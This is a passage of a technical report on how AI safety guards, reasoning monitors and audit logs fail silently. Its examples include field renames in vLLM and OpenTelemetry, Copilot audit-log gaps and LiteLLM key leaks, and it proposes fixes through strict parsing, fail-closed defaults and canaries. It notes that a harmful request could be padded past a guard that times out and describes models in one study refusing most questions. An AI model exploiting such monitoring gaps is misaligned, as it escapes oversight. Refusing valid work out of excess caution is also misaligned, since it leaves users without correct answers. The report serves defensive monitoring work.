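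### How often publicly reported failures are silent

Single cases can't show how common silent failures are. The only count in this literature is Bajaj's, in which 19 of 36 public incidents, or 53%, were silent. The total combines very different kinds of failure. These numbers of silent incidents follow from the percentages that Bajaj gives for each kind:

| Kind of failure | Public incidents | Silent |
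| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety and compliance | 13 | 8 |
| Integration | 10 | 4 |
| Evaluation | 5 | 5 |
| Infrastructure | 4 | 0 |
| Model drift | 4 | 2 |

The evaluation failures are silent by definition, because Bajaj uses that class for cases where the measuring system itself has failed. Excluding them lowers the figure from 53% to 45% (14 of 31). Bajaj's abstract instead names a sixth class, operational failures, as the one that is silent by definition, but that class doesn't affect the 53% because all its incidents are synthetic.

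The 53% figure depends on one author's judgment, because Bajaj reports no check by a second person on whether each incident was silent. A second person did agree with Bajaj on all 20 incidents they reviewed, but that person was sorting them by kind of failure, using definitions they had been given. Bajaj discloses that this person wrote one of the studies the paper cites.

Bajaj also uses "silent" in two senses. In the first, people discover the failure weeks or months later through audits, complaints or manual review. In the second, no alert fired and somebody found the problem in one of those ways, however soon. Bajaj's example of a silent change in GPT-4 was discovered after about a week, so it meets the second definition but arguably not the first.

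Many of the incidents also have little to do with a guard losing its input. In one, a New York lawyer submitted a brief with six court cases that ChatGPT had invented. In another, Air Canada's chatbot promised a refund that the airline's policy didn't allow. Bajaj criticizes both cases because nobody had built a check between the model's answer and its use. The LiteLLM operators, by contrast, had a check and had reason to believe it was working.

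The LiteLLM case would be hard to place in Bajaj's categories. Bajaj counts a breaking change to a provider's interface as an infrastructure failure, but none of the four public infrastructure incidents was silent. Silent failures may be missing because people report an outage when a change stops an application, while a change that only disables a guard may never come to the attention of a court, regulator or newspaper.

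The 36 incidents are far from a random sample, because Bajaj looked for documented cases and most of those involved serious harm. Even if they were random, the uncertainty would range from about 37% to 68%. The typical time to discovery was 72 hours overall and 720 hours (30 days) for evaluation failures. Both figures exclude undiscovered failures, so the real delays are probably longer.

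## Logs and reasoning traces that lose their content

When a guard stops reading its input, a harmful request can reach the model within a minute. A logger that stops recording content has no such immediate effect, because requests don't wait for it. The missing content matters only when somebody checks the record, for example to find out which files an agent opened last month, and by then it is often too late to recover it. After repairing a guard, operators can recheck earlier requests only if the logger stored their text.

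A log can lose content in three ways, which differ in how easily people can notice the loss and undo it.

| What happened | Number of records | How to get the content back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The logger wrote no record | Too low, if anyone knows how many to expect | From another system, if one kept a copy |
| It wrote a record with an empty field | Normal | From another system, if one kept a copy |
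| It wrote a full record under a name that no query reads | Normal | Change the query |

A dashboard that reads only a field's old name can't distinguish an empty field from a renamed one. An operator who assumes the content is gone may let the records expire even though they still contain it.

### A model that seems not to reason

Reviewers read a model's reasoning partly to find plans that the model leaves out of its answer. vLLM, an open-source program for running openly available models on one's own machines, returns the reasoning in a separate field. Mellor renamed this field from `reasoning_content` to `reasoning` in *reasoning_content -> reasoning*, a change to 46 files. vLLM's *Reasoning Outputs* for version 0.11.1 said the old name would continue to work "for now" and encouraged developers to migrate in case a later version removed it. A model response that a user posted in *GLM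 4.7-FP8 Reasoning Start Issues?* in December 2025 still had both fields.

vLLM version 0.16.0, released in February 2026, removed the old name from responses. The removal takes up one line in release notes that cover 440 code changes. The notes also list "reasoning_content backward compatibility", which probably refers to requests. According to the vLLM interface documentation, the server still accepts the old name in messages from clients and renames it. A developer who tests the upgrade by sending an old conversation therefore gets no error.

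Two minor versions after the removal, the vLLM guide still said that the old name would continue to work. By June 2026, vLLM had replaced that statement with an instruction to use the new name. Anyone who checked the guide in between had good reason not to update their logger.

The sample code that vLLM offered before the rename shows what such a logger would do. Slightly shortened, it reads each chunk of a streamed answer like this:

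```
reasoning = getattr(delta, "reasoning_content", None) or None
```

Here `getattr` looks up a field and returns `None` if the field doesn't exist. The last two words turn an empty string into `None` as well. A comment in the sample describes this as extracting the text "safely", which is true for a chat window. But with version 0.16.0, the line returns `None` for every chunk, so a logger built on it stores a complete answer with no reasoning.

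That record looks normal, because models that don't reason also lack the field. Mellor also had to update a sample chatbot that checks whether a server supports reasoning by sending "Hi" and looking for the field. A copy that still used the old field name would treat a reasoning model as one that doesn't reason. Other samples read the field without a default, and old code written that way would normally crash.

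An empty field can also be correct for a model that does reason. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) maintains Inspect, a program for testing models. UK AISI's *Reasoning* notes that GPT-5.6 models may skip reasoning on prompts they judge easy. Still, a jump in the share of empty fields on the day of an upgrade is worth investigating.

Token counts can also help reveal missing content. The December response used 292 tokens, but its answer was only 14 words long. If a logger had kept only the answer and the count, the gap between them would have shown that the model had written much more.

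At least two real clients had this problem. According to a repair proposed in February 2026 for Roo Code, a coding assistant, one of its connectors read only the old name in streamed answers and didn't read reasoning at all in complete ones. Another Roo Code connector already read both names. In May, alvarobartt (2026) reported in *Fix reasoning parsing when streaming from AWS SageMaker AI* that Strands, a toolkit for building agents, would ignore streamed reasoning from Amazon's current vLLM package. Two earlier reports had blamed vLLM 0.19.1, presumably because the people who filed them were running that version. An automated reviewer found the same fault in the code for complete answers, and found no tests of reasoning in the connector's test file.

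The two reports show that the rename affected working software and that its users needed up to three months to trace it. Neither report mentions a safety monitor or shows that anyone missed a dangerous plan.

A logger that reads only the new name would lose reasoning from servers that still use the old one. Google Cloud's *Thinking for open models* shows a DeepSeek model returning its reasoning under `reasoning_content`. Inspect reads both names and also looks for reasoning between tags in the answer. Lenient parsing is especially useful here because checking an extra name adds very little risk.

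Inspect would still miss text stored under a third field name, and its default settings would make that text hard to recover. According to UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026), Inspect has by default kept a model's raw response only when an error occurs since February 2026. A renamed field causes no error, so Inspect would keep no raw copy by default. Since October, Inspect has been stricter about truncated logs, raising an error where it used to read them as empty.

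### When the parser misses a tag

The reasoning can also disappear from its field even if the field isn't renamed. Many models write their reasoning and answer as one text, with tags marking where the reasoning starts and ends. vLLM uses a different parser for each family of models to split the two.

The December response came from GLM-4.7, which had left out the opening tag. The parser found no reasoning, so it returned an empty reasoning field and put the whole text in the answer. In February, another user reported the same symptom with a smaller GLM model in *Reasoning content is output in 'content' when serving with vLLM*. That model used 1,065 tokens to describe vLLM in one sentence, and the reasoning field was empty.

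The vLLM parser for Qwen3 is designed to handle output without an opening reasoning tag, because the server normally puts that tag in the prompt. If the closing tag is missing too, the text could be either reasoning or an answer. When the user has left reasoning switched on, the parser treats the text as reasoning that was cut off when the model reached its output limit.

| What the model writes | GLM parser | Qwen3 parser, reasoning on |
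| --- | --- | --- |
| Both tags | Splits the text | Splits the text |
| Closing tag only | Puts everything in the answer | Splits the text |
| Neither tag | Puts everything in the answer | Puts everything in the reasoning |

In all of these cases, the response still contains all the text, so a logger that stores both the reasoning and answer fields loses nothing. But a monitor that reads only the reasoning field gets nothing from GLM-4.7, and an output guard that reads only the answer field would get nothing from a Qwen3 model that answered without tags.

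For Google's Gemma 4, developers disagreed about whether the loss was a bug. jacobzhang22, in *[Bugfix] Fix Gemma4 non-streaming reasoning parsing*, found that the server removed the markers around the reasoning before the text reached the parser. Another contributor replied that this was intended and that users who wanted the reasoning in its own field had to tell the server to keep the markers. jacobzhang22 withdrew the fix. A third contributor objected that switching on reasoning should be enough, since users shouldn't need to know how the server handles markers. The second contributor agreed to try another fix. Until it arrived, an operator could switch on reasoning and see better answers while the reasoning field in the logs stayed empty.

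### Prompts and answers under new names

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. A program that follows it emits a *span* for each operation, such as a call to a model, and attaches details as named attributes. Dashboards and alerts look up these details by name.

The names for prompts and answers have changed. In version 1.27.0, OpenTelemetry put a model's full response in `gen_ai.completion`. The newer conventions use `gen_ai.output.messages` for responses and `gen_ai.input.messages` for prompts. The structure inside the attribute has changed as well:

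| | Version 1.27.0 | Newer conventions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attribute for the response | `gen_ai.completion` | `gen_ai.output.messages` |
| Text of a simple answer | `[0].content` | `[0].parts[0].content` |

An engineer who corrects only the attribute's name will have a query that finds the right record and still extracts no text from it.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends that libraries following version 1.36.0 or earlier keep emitting the names they already use during the transition. If an operator sets the variable `OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN` to `gen_ai_latest_experimental`, the library emits the newest names it supports instead of the old ones.

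This is safer for an existing dashboard than vLLM's removal was, because upgrading the library alone shouldn't change anything. But the new setting provides no period when both names work, and the engineer who sets the variable may not know who reads the old attributes.

Suppose a company makes 10,000 model calls a day, and its dashboard counts the answers that contain the word "password", usually about 20. After an engineer opts in, the dashboard still shows 10,000 calls, because counting calls doesn't require their text, but the "password" count drops to zero, which the security team may mistake for an improvement.

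The text may also be missing because nobody turned on recording. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* makes `gen_ai.input.messages` opt-in, so a library that follows the conventions doesn't record prompts by default.

| Names in use | Recording of text | Dashboard with old names | Text in the log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old | On | Shows the text | Yes |
| New | On | Empty | Yes |
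| New | Off | Empty | No |

The database company Greptime (2026) noted in May that the conventions were still in development at version 1.41 and that names and structures might change. The OpenTelemetry registry now marks these attributes as moved to a separate repository, so an engineer who checks only the old pages may miss the next change.

Some libraries use their own field names. Vercel's AI library stores prompts in `ai.prompt.messages` and answers in `ai.response.text`, according to a post on the company's forum, *OpenTelemetry Gen AI Semantic Conventions Support*. Monitoring tools that expect the standard names can't extract the text without an adapter, so they don't display the conversation even though the record is complete.

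### Log losses at Microsoft

Microsoft lost part of its business customers' security logs in September 2024. According to a customer notice quoted by Business Insider, a bug stopped some of its internal monitoring agents from uploading log data properly between 2 and 19 September. The affected products included Entra, which manages sign-ins, and Sentinel, which companies use to look for attacks. Customer-facing services all stayed up, and Microsoft wrote that the fault "only affected the collection of log events". CISO2CISO reports that problems continued for some services until 3 October.

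An update caused the loss, though it apparently did not change an interface. BeyondMachines' *Microsoft reports losing part of its enterprise customers' security logs* traces the bug to an attempt to fix a limit in the logging service. A Microsoft vice-president told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had solved the problem by rolling back a service change.

A smaller fault that summer left some sign-in records incomplete. In a notice reproduced in Graphisoft's *Microsoft Incident* (2024), Microsoft said that for 40 days some customers couldn't see the final error results of certain sign-in attempts because of a configuration change in a recent deployment. A count of sign-ins would have looked normal, but a search for failed ones could have missed some.

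Unlike those two cases, the omission reported in August 2025 involved an AI system, Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot can summarise a company's files, and its audit log should show which files it opened for whom. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Zack Korman describes asking Copilot to summarise a file but not link to it. Copilot did so, and the log didn't show that it had opened the file. Korman had noticed the gap by chance while testing a product that relied on the log.

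Accounts differ on how much was missing. Korman calls the log empty, heise online's *AI assistant* describes an empty log entry, and Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a gap in the contents of the audit events. If the last two are right, the entries still existed, and a company that counted Copilot interactions would have found the usual number.

A user could produce the omission with an ordinary instruction, without any interface change. The behaviour suggests that the log depended on the files Copilot linked to in its answer, when it should have recorded the files Copilot opened. Korman reported the problem in July, and Microsoft planned a full fix for 17 August. He says that Microsoft rated the problem "important" but told him it had no plans to inform customers, who would then have had no reason to doubt their older logs.

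In Copilot Studio, some records were missing entirely. Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, carried out administrative actions that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged, waited 24 hours and compared the log with the list. An editor could remove an agent's login requirement, share the agent, publish a new version or switch off its conversation log without leaving a record. Because switching off the conversation log left no record, the loss of many other records could also go unnoticed.

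Microsoft repaired the logging, and Knowles confirmed in October 2025 that all four events appeared. In November, two of them no longer appeared consistently, which Knowles noticed only by repeating the test. Microsoft's engineers couldn't reproduce the problem, and it remained when Knowles published the findings in March 2026. The failure shows that a repaired logger can fail again within weeks, but it isn't evidence of version drift because its cause is unknown.

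### When a log keeps too much

Storing everything avoids most of these losses but can leave credentials in guards' logs, as LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (March 2026) describes. During a call, LiteLLM keeps in memory the request's headers, which can include API keys. Some operators had written guards that returned the entire request instead of a short result. LiteLLM logged whatever the guard returned, including the headers in plain text.

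The keys could then appear in the spending logs that administrators read and in OpenTelemetry traces. LiteLLM said this happened because internal data was not fully removed before logging. No interface change was involved. The report lists the duration as unknown. LiteLLM fixed the fault in version 1.82.3 and told affected operators to replace any credentials that might have leaked.

The risk of logging secrets complicates the earlier case for storing the original message. A logger that copies only the fields on its list loses the reasoning when `reasoning` replaces `reasoning_content`, but one that copies everything except known secrets will also copy any new secret stored under an unfamiliar name.

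A logger could instead record the name and length of each unlisted field, but not its contents. After the vLLM upgrade, the log would have shown an unknown field called `reasoning` with hundreds of characters. In the LiteLLM case, it would have shown that `secret_fields` was present without revealing a key. The reasoning text would still be missing until somebody noticed the new field and added it to the list. An operator who can't accept that gap could keep complete originals for a few days in a separate store that very few people can open.

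## Strict parsing, failing closed and continuous testing

A logger that finds an unfamiliar field can record its name and length and leave the rest for later, but a guard has to act on the request now. The invented guard skipped the field and returned "safe". A strict guard needs a way to report that it has no verdict, and its operator has to decide in advance what happens to the request in that case.

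### A guard that can return "not checked"

Here is a stricter version of the invented guard:

```
function input_guard(request):
    if request.version not in REVIEWED_VERSIONS:
        return NOT_CHECKED("version")          # (1)
    texts = []
    for field in all_fields(request):
        if field.path in TEXT_FIELDS:
            texts.append(field.value)
        else if field.path not in METADATA_FIELDS:
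            return NOT_CHECKED(field.path)     # (2)
    if join(texts) is empty:
        return NOT_CHECKED("no text")          # (3)
    return read_verdict(classifier(join(texts)))   # (4)
```

A path includes the type of the part, so when text first arrives in a part of type `input_text`, its path is on neither list and the guard stops at (2). The metadata list holds only fields that the developers have looked up. The version test at (1) covers changes that keep every field name, but it isn't enough because providers such as Anthropic add optional fields without changing the version. At (3), a message that contains only an image returns "not checked", which is correct because the guard reads only text.

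When the result is `NOT_CHECKED`, the gateway looks up whether to refuse the request, hold it for a person or a slower check (quarantine), remove the unknown field, or let the request through and mark it. Because the parser doesn't make this choice, an operator can use the same guard to refuse unchecked requests to a payment tool and allow them in a spelling corrector.

The verdict at (4) needs as much care as the request. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranks the requirements that programs place on a model's reply by how hard they are to break. A requirement that appears only in the prompt fails whenever the model ignores it. If the program tests the reply, the requirement fails only when the test has a bug. The strongest requirements are those the model has no way to break, for example because the program never offers it the forbidden tool.

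The weakest way to restrict a judge's output is to write "answer only safe or unsafe" in the prompt. A parser that rejects every other word is stronger, and constraining the output to a schema is stronger still, although a reply can still hit its length limit. But a schema also forces a judge that would have refused or written something odd to pick a permitted label, so the operator loses the reply that would have revealed the problem. Zhang and colleagues ran into a version of this when they compared the probabilities of two labels, because the comparison always produced a winner. The schema should therefore include a label such as `cannot_judge`, which the parser turns into `NOT_CHECKED`.

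Weng and colleagues examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agents call a model. In 82% of them the program checked something both before and after the call, but only 5.3% met every requirement on the researchers' list. A separate model wrote that list from a description of each call's purpose, without seeing the code, and human reviewers checked it. The 5.3% depends on how demanding the list was, but the size of the gap between the two figures suggests that having a check is poor evidence that the check is adequate. In one of the agents, Google's Gemini CLI, an optional policy check returned "allow" when the model's reply was empty or unreadable, or when the call failed.

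*PolicyGuard*, by contrast, blocks after a network error or ten seconds without a reply, as it does after an unreadable verdict. This is safer, provided the log records these errors separately from real blocks.

The gateway described in LangWatch's *Guardrails* usually distinguishes a check that couldn't run from one that rejected the request. By default it refuses the request in both cases, but it uses a different error code when it can't reach the checking service. If the operator has chosen to fail open, the gateway marks the request in its trace and records the cause. When a client opens a realtime voice session, the gateway skips all guards and adds a "not applied" header to the response that gives the reason. However, a checking program that crashes produces the same error code as a genuine block, and only the message differs. An allowed request also carries no header confirming that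 a guard ran, so the absence of a "not applied" header shows only that the request didn't take a route LangWatch knows the gateway skips.

Test software has the same problem. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) describes a harness for measuring the damage agents do. A spelling mistake in a checker's configuration would have silently removed the checker, which could have turned a failure into a pass. An empty list of runs would have counted as "stalled-clean". Neither flaw had affected a result, and the researchers added assertions to prevent either from doing so after a later change.

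### Valid messages with a changed meaning

All of these measures depend on something looking wrong. They differ in what they can see.

| Measure | Catches | Misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewed list of fields | New places for text | A listed field that now means something else |
| Declared version | Announced changes, even under the same names | Changes within one version |
| Schema for the verdict | Prose, missing labels, empty JSON | A wrong verdict in the right format |
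| "Not checked" as a result | Errors that would have become "safe" | A check that ran on the wrong evidence |

Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs programs across many machines, changed the meaning of one of its fields between versions. The field, called a selector, specifies which running programs a setting protects from interruptions such as maintenance. According to Kubernetes' *Deprecated API Migration Guide*, an empty selector covered no programs in the beta version of the interface but covers every program in the namespace (a named section of the system) in version 1. The field's name, type and value are the same in both, so a strict parser accepts it either way, and only the declared version shows which meaning applies.

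GitHub's MCP server changed the meaning of an omitted `private` field. Nothing in the call itself showed the change, so a strict guard would have accepted the call.

Strict parsing also doesn't help when a probe's score shifts, because the shifted score is still a valid number in the expected range. Rejecting any model version the developers haven't tested would at least force somebody to check the probe's threshold.

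### Kubernetes changed its defaults

Kubernetes also has a close equivalent of a guard, called an *admission webhook*. Before Kubernetes accepts a change, such as a request to start a program, its central server can send the request to this separate program, which answers "allowed" or "not allowed". Some webhooks can also modify the request. The interface keeps changing, and whoever owns the webhook often doesn't own the interface.

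The Kubernetes beta interface for configuring webhooks had two lenient defaults. If a webhook returned an error or took too long, the server ignored the failure and accepted the request. The server also sent a webhook only the requests that exactly matched the interface versions in its rules. Version 1 reversed both defaults, so errors and timeouts block the request, and rules match equivalent versions. It also made administrators state which versions of the review message their webhook can read. Kubernetes removed the beta in release 1.22.

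Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* shows why exact matching was a problem. Administrators could create a deployment (a program with a set number of running copies) through more than one version of the interface. A webhook with a rule for only one of them missed the rest:

| Webhook's rule names | Request arrives through | Exact matching | Equivalent matching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `apps/v1` | `apps/v1` | Checked | Checked |
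| `apps/v1` | `extensions/v1beta1`, while available | Not checked | Converted, then checked |
| `extensions/v1beta1`, since removed | `apps/v1` | Not checked | Not checked |

The second row shows the same kind of gap as the one between Chat Completions and Responses. Equivalent matching closes it by converting the request to a version the webhook can handle, and the server also sends the webhook the original request's version. In the third row, this stops working because Kubernetes removed the old version. The server no longer treated that version as equivalent to any other, so a webhook registered only for it stopped receiving new deployments. Kubernetes therefore advises administrators to register for stable versions.

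Some AI gateways already convert requests for their guards in the same way. Conversion is easier for Kubernetes because the project defines both versions, while a gateway converts between formats that other companies own. Some content, such as a conversation stored on the provider's server, has no counterpart in the older format, so text can also disappear during conversion.

Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* describes the drawbacks of the stricter defaults. When a webhook is down, the server rejects harmless requests. A webhook can also block its own recovery if the server needs its approval to restart it. For webhooks that modify requests, Kubernetes recommends failing open and having a later check validate the final result. The equivalent for AI would be a redaction guard that may fail open because a second guard, which fails closed, checks for passwords in whatever the gateway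 is about to send. This works only if the two guards use separate code to extract the text, unlike LiteLLM's eight guards, which shared it.

Kubernetes counts rejections separately according to whether the webhook refused the request or failed to answer. Because this count includes only rejections, it omits errors that an administrator has switched back to ignoring.

Kubernetes is a precedent for the design, but its documentation doesn't report how many requests went unchecked under the old defaults or how many outages the new defaults caused, so it can't be used to measure the design's benefits.

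### The price of refusing

Suppose a guard can't run on 0.1% of 10 million daily requests. Failing open lets those 10,000 requests through unchecked, and failing closed refuses them all. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and the failures occur at random, failing closed blocks about ten harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones. Holding all 10,000 for review, at one minute each, would take about 167 hours a day, or about 21 people working eight-hour shifts.

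An operator could reasonably fail open for a recipe assistant and fail closed for an agent that transfers money. But failures often aren't random. If the guard times out on long inputs, anyone who discovers this can pad a harmful request until it passes. Retrying helps with brief faults. If each attempt failed independently 0.1% of the time, one retry would reduce failures from 10,000 requests a day to about ten. Retrying doesn't help with an unknown field, which will still be unknown on the second attempt.

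A format change also affects far more than 0.1% of requests. If it affects a route with 5% of traffic, a guard that fails closed refuses 500,000 requests a day until its developers update the guard.

Google Cloud had an outage of this kind on 12 June 2025. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), published by its customer Ventrata, reproduces Google's account of the outage. The fault was in Service Control, which checks whether each request to Google's interfaces is authorised and within its quota. On 29 May, engineers added a new kind of quota check to Service Control and released it region by region. No policy used the new check yet, so the faulty code never ran during the rollout.

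Two weeks later, somebody added a policy with unintended blank fields, and the database copied it around the world within seconds. The new code couldn't handle a blank field, so Service Control crashed, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again. Engineers identified the cause within ten minutes and had switched off the new check everywhere within 40 minutes. Recovery took up to two hours and 40 minutes in the slowest region, because the restarting servers overloaded the database they depended on.

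Google promised to divide Service Control into separate parts and make it fail open, so that it can still serve requests when one check fails. This is the opposite of the Kubernetes defaults. It makes sense for quotas, because if a quota check is down for an hour, some customers use more than their allowance. But Service Control also checks authorisation, where failing open could admit people without permission, and it is unclear from the account which checks the promise covers.

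The outage is weaker evidence against strict parsing than it may seem, because the requests failed when the program crashed on bad input, much as Cloudflare's proxy did, and not because anyone had chosen to refuse them. A strict parser that checked policies before they entered the database would have rejected the one with blank fields and left the previous policy in force, so only that update would have failed. Operators of AI guards can check their own configuration in the same way. They can also set the failure mode for each check separately, which seems better than one setting for a whole gateway.

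The outage also took down the infrastructure behind Google's status page and the monitoring that some customers ran on Google Cloud, so those customers had no signal that anything was wrong. Monitoring for a safety check should run on separate infrastructure from the check itself.

### Counting by route

A strict guard reports fields it doesn't recognise, but it can't report requests that never reach it or block decisions that are lost after it returns them. An operator has to check results to find these failures, and a single total is unlikely to reveal them.

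Suppose a guard blocks 1,000 requests a day and then goes blind on a route with 5% of the traffic. If that route had its proportional share of blocks, the total falls by about 50. Even with perfectly steady traffic, chance alone makes the total vary from day to day. If blocks occur independently, the standard deviation is the square root of the average count:

√1,000 ≈ 32.

| Blocks per day | Before | After | Ordinary variation |
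| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All routes together | 1,000 | 950 | about 32 |
| The affected route | 50 | 0 | about 7 |

A fall of 50 in the total is about 1.6 standard deviations, which chance alone would produce roughly once every two and a half weeks, so an operator who investigated every such fall would soon stop investigating them. If the guard is working, the chance of a day without a block on the affected route is e⁻⁵⁰, or about 2 in 10²². The operator wouldn't need to wait a whole day, because three hours and 20 minutes without a block would happen by chance only about one time in 1,000.

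Counting over a longer period makes a drop in the total a little easier to detect. After four days, 200 blocks would be missing, compared with ordinary variation of about 63. But real traffic varies more than this calculation assumes, because weekends, holidays and new customers all change the count.

Block counts are much less useful on routes where blocks are rare. If the guard normally blocks one request a day on a route, 37% of days will have no blocks, and it takes a week without blocks before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. On a route where nobody has sent anything harmful, the count is zero whether or not the guard works. Operators can also count "not checked" results and characters read for each route, since neither count depends on harmful traffic.

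### One canary for every route

Operators can also test the guard without harmful traffic by regularly sending a live canary, a harmless request containing a marker, through the production gateway and confirming that the gateway blocks it. As in Liao's canary contracts, the marker should be only in the field under test. Each canary also needs an otherwise identical request without the marker that must get through, because a guard that refuses everything would pass the first test.

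The choice of routes for canaries matters more than the number of canaries. An operator might pick routes at random in proportion to their traffic, to mimic real use. If a broken route carries a share *p* of the traffic, the chance that *n* canaries sent this way all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Broken route's share of traffic | Chance that 20 random canaries all miss it | Random canaries needed for a 99% chance of finding it |
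| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 36% | 90 |
| 1% | 82% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 4,603 |

When each route has its own canary, one canary is enough to find the fault in every row, provided the fault affects every request on the route. Even if 20 routes carried equal traffic, 20 randomly placed canaries would leave about seven routes untested on average, while assigning one to each route would test them all. Random sampling works worst on small routes, which are often the newest and so the most likely to lack coverage.

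Testing 20 routes every five minutes takes 5,760 canary requests a day, less than 0.06% of 10 million daily requests. If a route with 5% of the traffic broke just after a test, about 1,700 requests would pass through it before the next test. With daily tests, that number could reach 500,000.

Someone still has to list the routes. Two interfaces, streamed or unstreamed answers, and three kinds of content (text, images and tool results) already give twelve. A list written from memory will miss any route nobody thought of, so it is better to build the list from traffic. The gateway can record each combination of interface and field paths that occurs and report any without a canary.

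Canaries also have to take the same path as ordinary requests. If the gateway exempts test accounts from a rule, canaries sent from those accounts don't test whether that rule works. Canaries also don't replace the stored prompts that reveal a drifted threshold.

### Wrong answers with a success code

Two studies from November 2026 measured how well different checks catch faults that produce no error. Neither tested safety guards, but a guard's operator has to choose between the same kinds of checks.

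Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, studied agents that query databases. They first sent slightly wrong queries to 15 public research services. Ten services parsed the queries leniently, ignoring at least one misnamed filter and returning the full, unfiltered count with a success code. In one case the count was 691 times too large. The other five parsed strictly and rejected unknown filters with an error.

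They then gave agents counting tasks on a test service that silently mishandled filters. Their external check, which runs in the software around the model, relies on arithmetic. Suppose 100 samples in a catalogue come from livers and 30 of those come from women. The count with the second condition and the count with its opposite must add up to the count without it:

30 + 70 = 100.

If the service ignores the second condition, all three queries return 100, and 100 + 100 ≠ 100. The software tries once more, and if the result fails again, it withholds the count from the agent. Three models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family gave these results, averaged where the table covers all three:

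| Method | Wrong answers when the service was faulty | Correct answers when it worked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No check | 59.0–89.4% | 92.1% |
| The model runs the check itself | 2.5–6.9% | 20.4% |
| External check | 0.0–1.4% | 98.1% |

Sol, the flagship of the three, had the highest error rate without a check. When the models checked themselves, they gave few wrong answers, apparently because they refused to answer most questions, including those where nothing was wrong. The external check didn't make them more cautious on working services.

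Warnings helped much less. Among seven openly available models, the share of wrong answers was 74.0% without a check and 70.1% when the software warned the agent that the count had failed. Many of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. Telling the agents that they could answer "cannot be determined" lowered the share to 18.2%, and withholding the count lowered it to 1.7%. This is a good reason to have the gateway act on a guard's "not checked" result in code, since telling the agent that the guard didn't read an attachment may change very little.

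The check prevents wrong answers by leading the agents to give up. On the faulty service, the seven models' correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, because the agents mostly reported that they couldn't determine the count. The low error rates apply only to faults that the arithmetic can expose. On six new kinds of fault, the check reduced wrong answers from 61.1% to 24.5%.

Dip and colleagues also tested strict parsing alone. On nine real services, they gave agents documentation that misnamed one filter, and 89.8% of the seven models' answers were wrong. When the software rejected any parameter missing from the service's published list, wrong answers fell to 21.0% and correct ones rose from 3.5% to 70.8%. Unlike a withheld count, the rejection showed the agent what to fix. But when the documentation instead gave the wrong date format for a valid parameter, every answer was wrong with the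 strict check, compared with 97.1% without it. The check missed this error because the parameter's name was correct.

A guard's verdicts can't be checked with an equation the way counts can, because harmfulness isn't a sum. A weaker check is that the same guard should give the same verdict when the same text is sent through two interfaces. An operator can test this without deciding whether the verdict is right.

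The other study, *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), examines repairs made after an interface changes. The researchers collected 73 programming tasks based on documented changes in the programming platforms Python and Node.js and the database SQLite. In one task, a program that used to print `Priority.HIGH` prints `3` after the upgrade, without an error. The researchers listed possible repairs for each task, ran them all, and measured how many wrong ones each release test would accept.

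With ordinary inputs, the test accepted 41.0% of the wrong repairs. Adding one input, written from the release note to exercise the documented change, reduced this to 6.5%, and the test still rejected 1.0% of the correct repairs. In an earlier, smaller study, the team checked only that the program ran and printed output of the right shape and type, and this check accepted 80% of the wrong repairs. A strict schema check without a test of behaviour is similar to that check.

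Testing repairs with extra inputs based on the release note applies almost directly to guards, which need repair after every interface change, increasingly by coding agents. The agent-written repair to LiteLLM that stored a redaction in the wrong field would have passed a test that checked only for a redaction. If, according to the release note, text now arrives in parts of type `input_text`, the extra input is a canary in such a part. When Chen and colleagues had a language model write up to three extra inputs from the release note, without seeing the program, the test accepted 7.0% of the wrong repairs. It accepted 15.7% when they used only the inputs for which the model labeled the old output as still required, because the model had tended to exclude inputs that exposed the change. A team that lets a model write canaries shouldn't let it decide what the guard may stop blocking.

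These percentages depend on the list of possible repairs. With a larger list, the acceptance rate was 27.8% with the ordinary inputs and 4.5% with the extra input. In a further test, models wrote whole programs. For two openly available models, the extra input cut the share of wrong programs accepted from 51.7% to 11.4% and from 65.3% to 11.3%. For GPT-5.6 Luna, which made fewer mistakes, the share fell only from 71.3% to 48.1%, though that result is based on only 23 wrong programs.

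Some wrong repairs still passed Chen and colleagues' tests because each extra input tests only one point, and a repair can be right there and wrong nearby. They also built 297 wrong repairs that matched the old output on ordinary inputs. Of these, 31 passed the researchers' extra input, 24 passed the model's extra input, and ten passed both. For a guard, this suggests placing canaries at several points in a changed interface, such as the first and last parts of a message, a part nested inside a tool result, and a part that follows an image.
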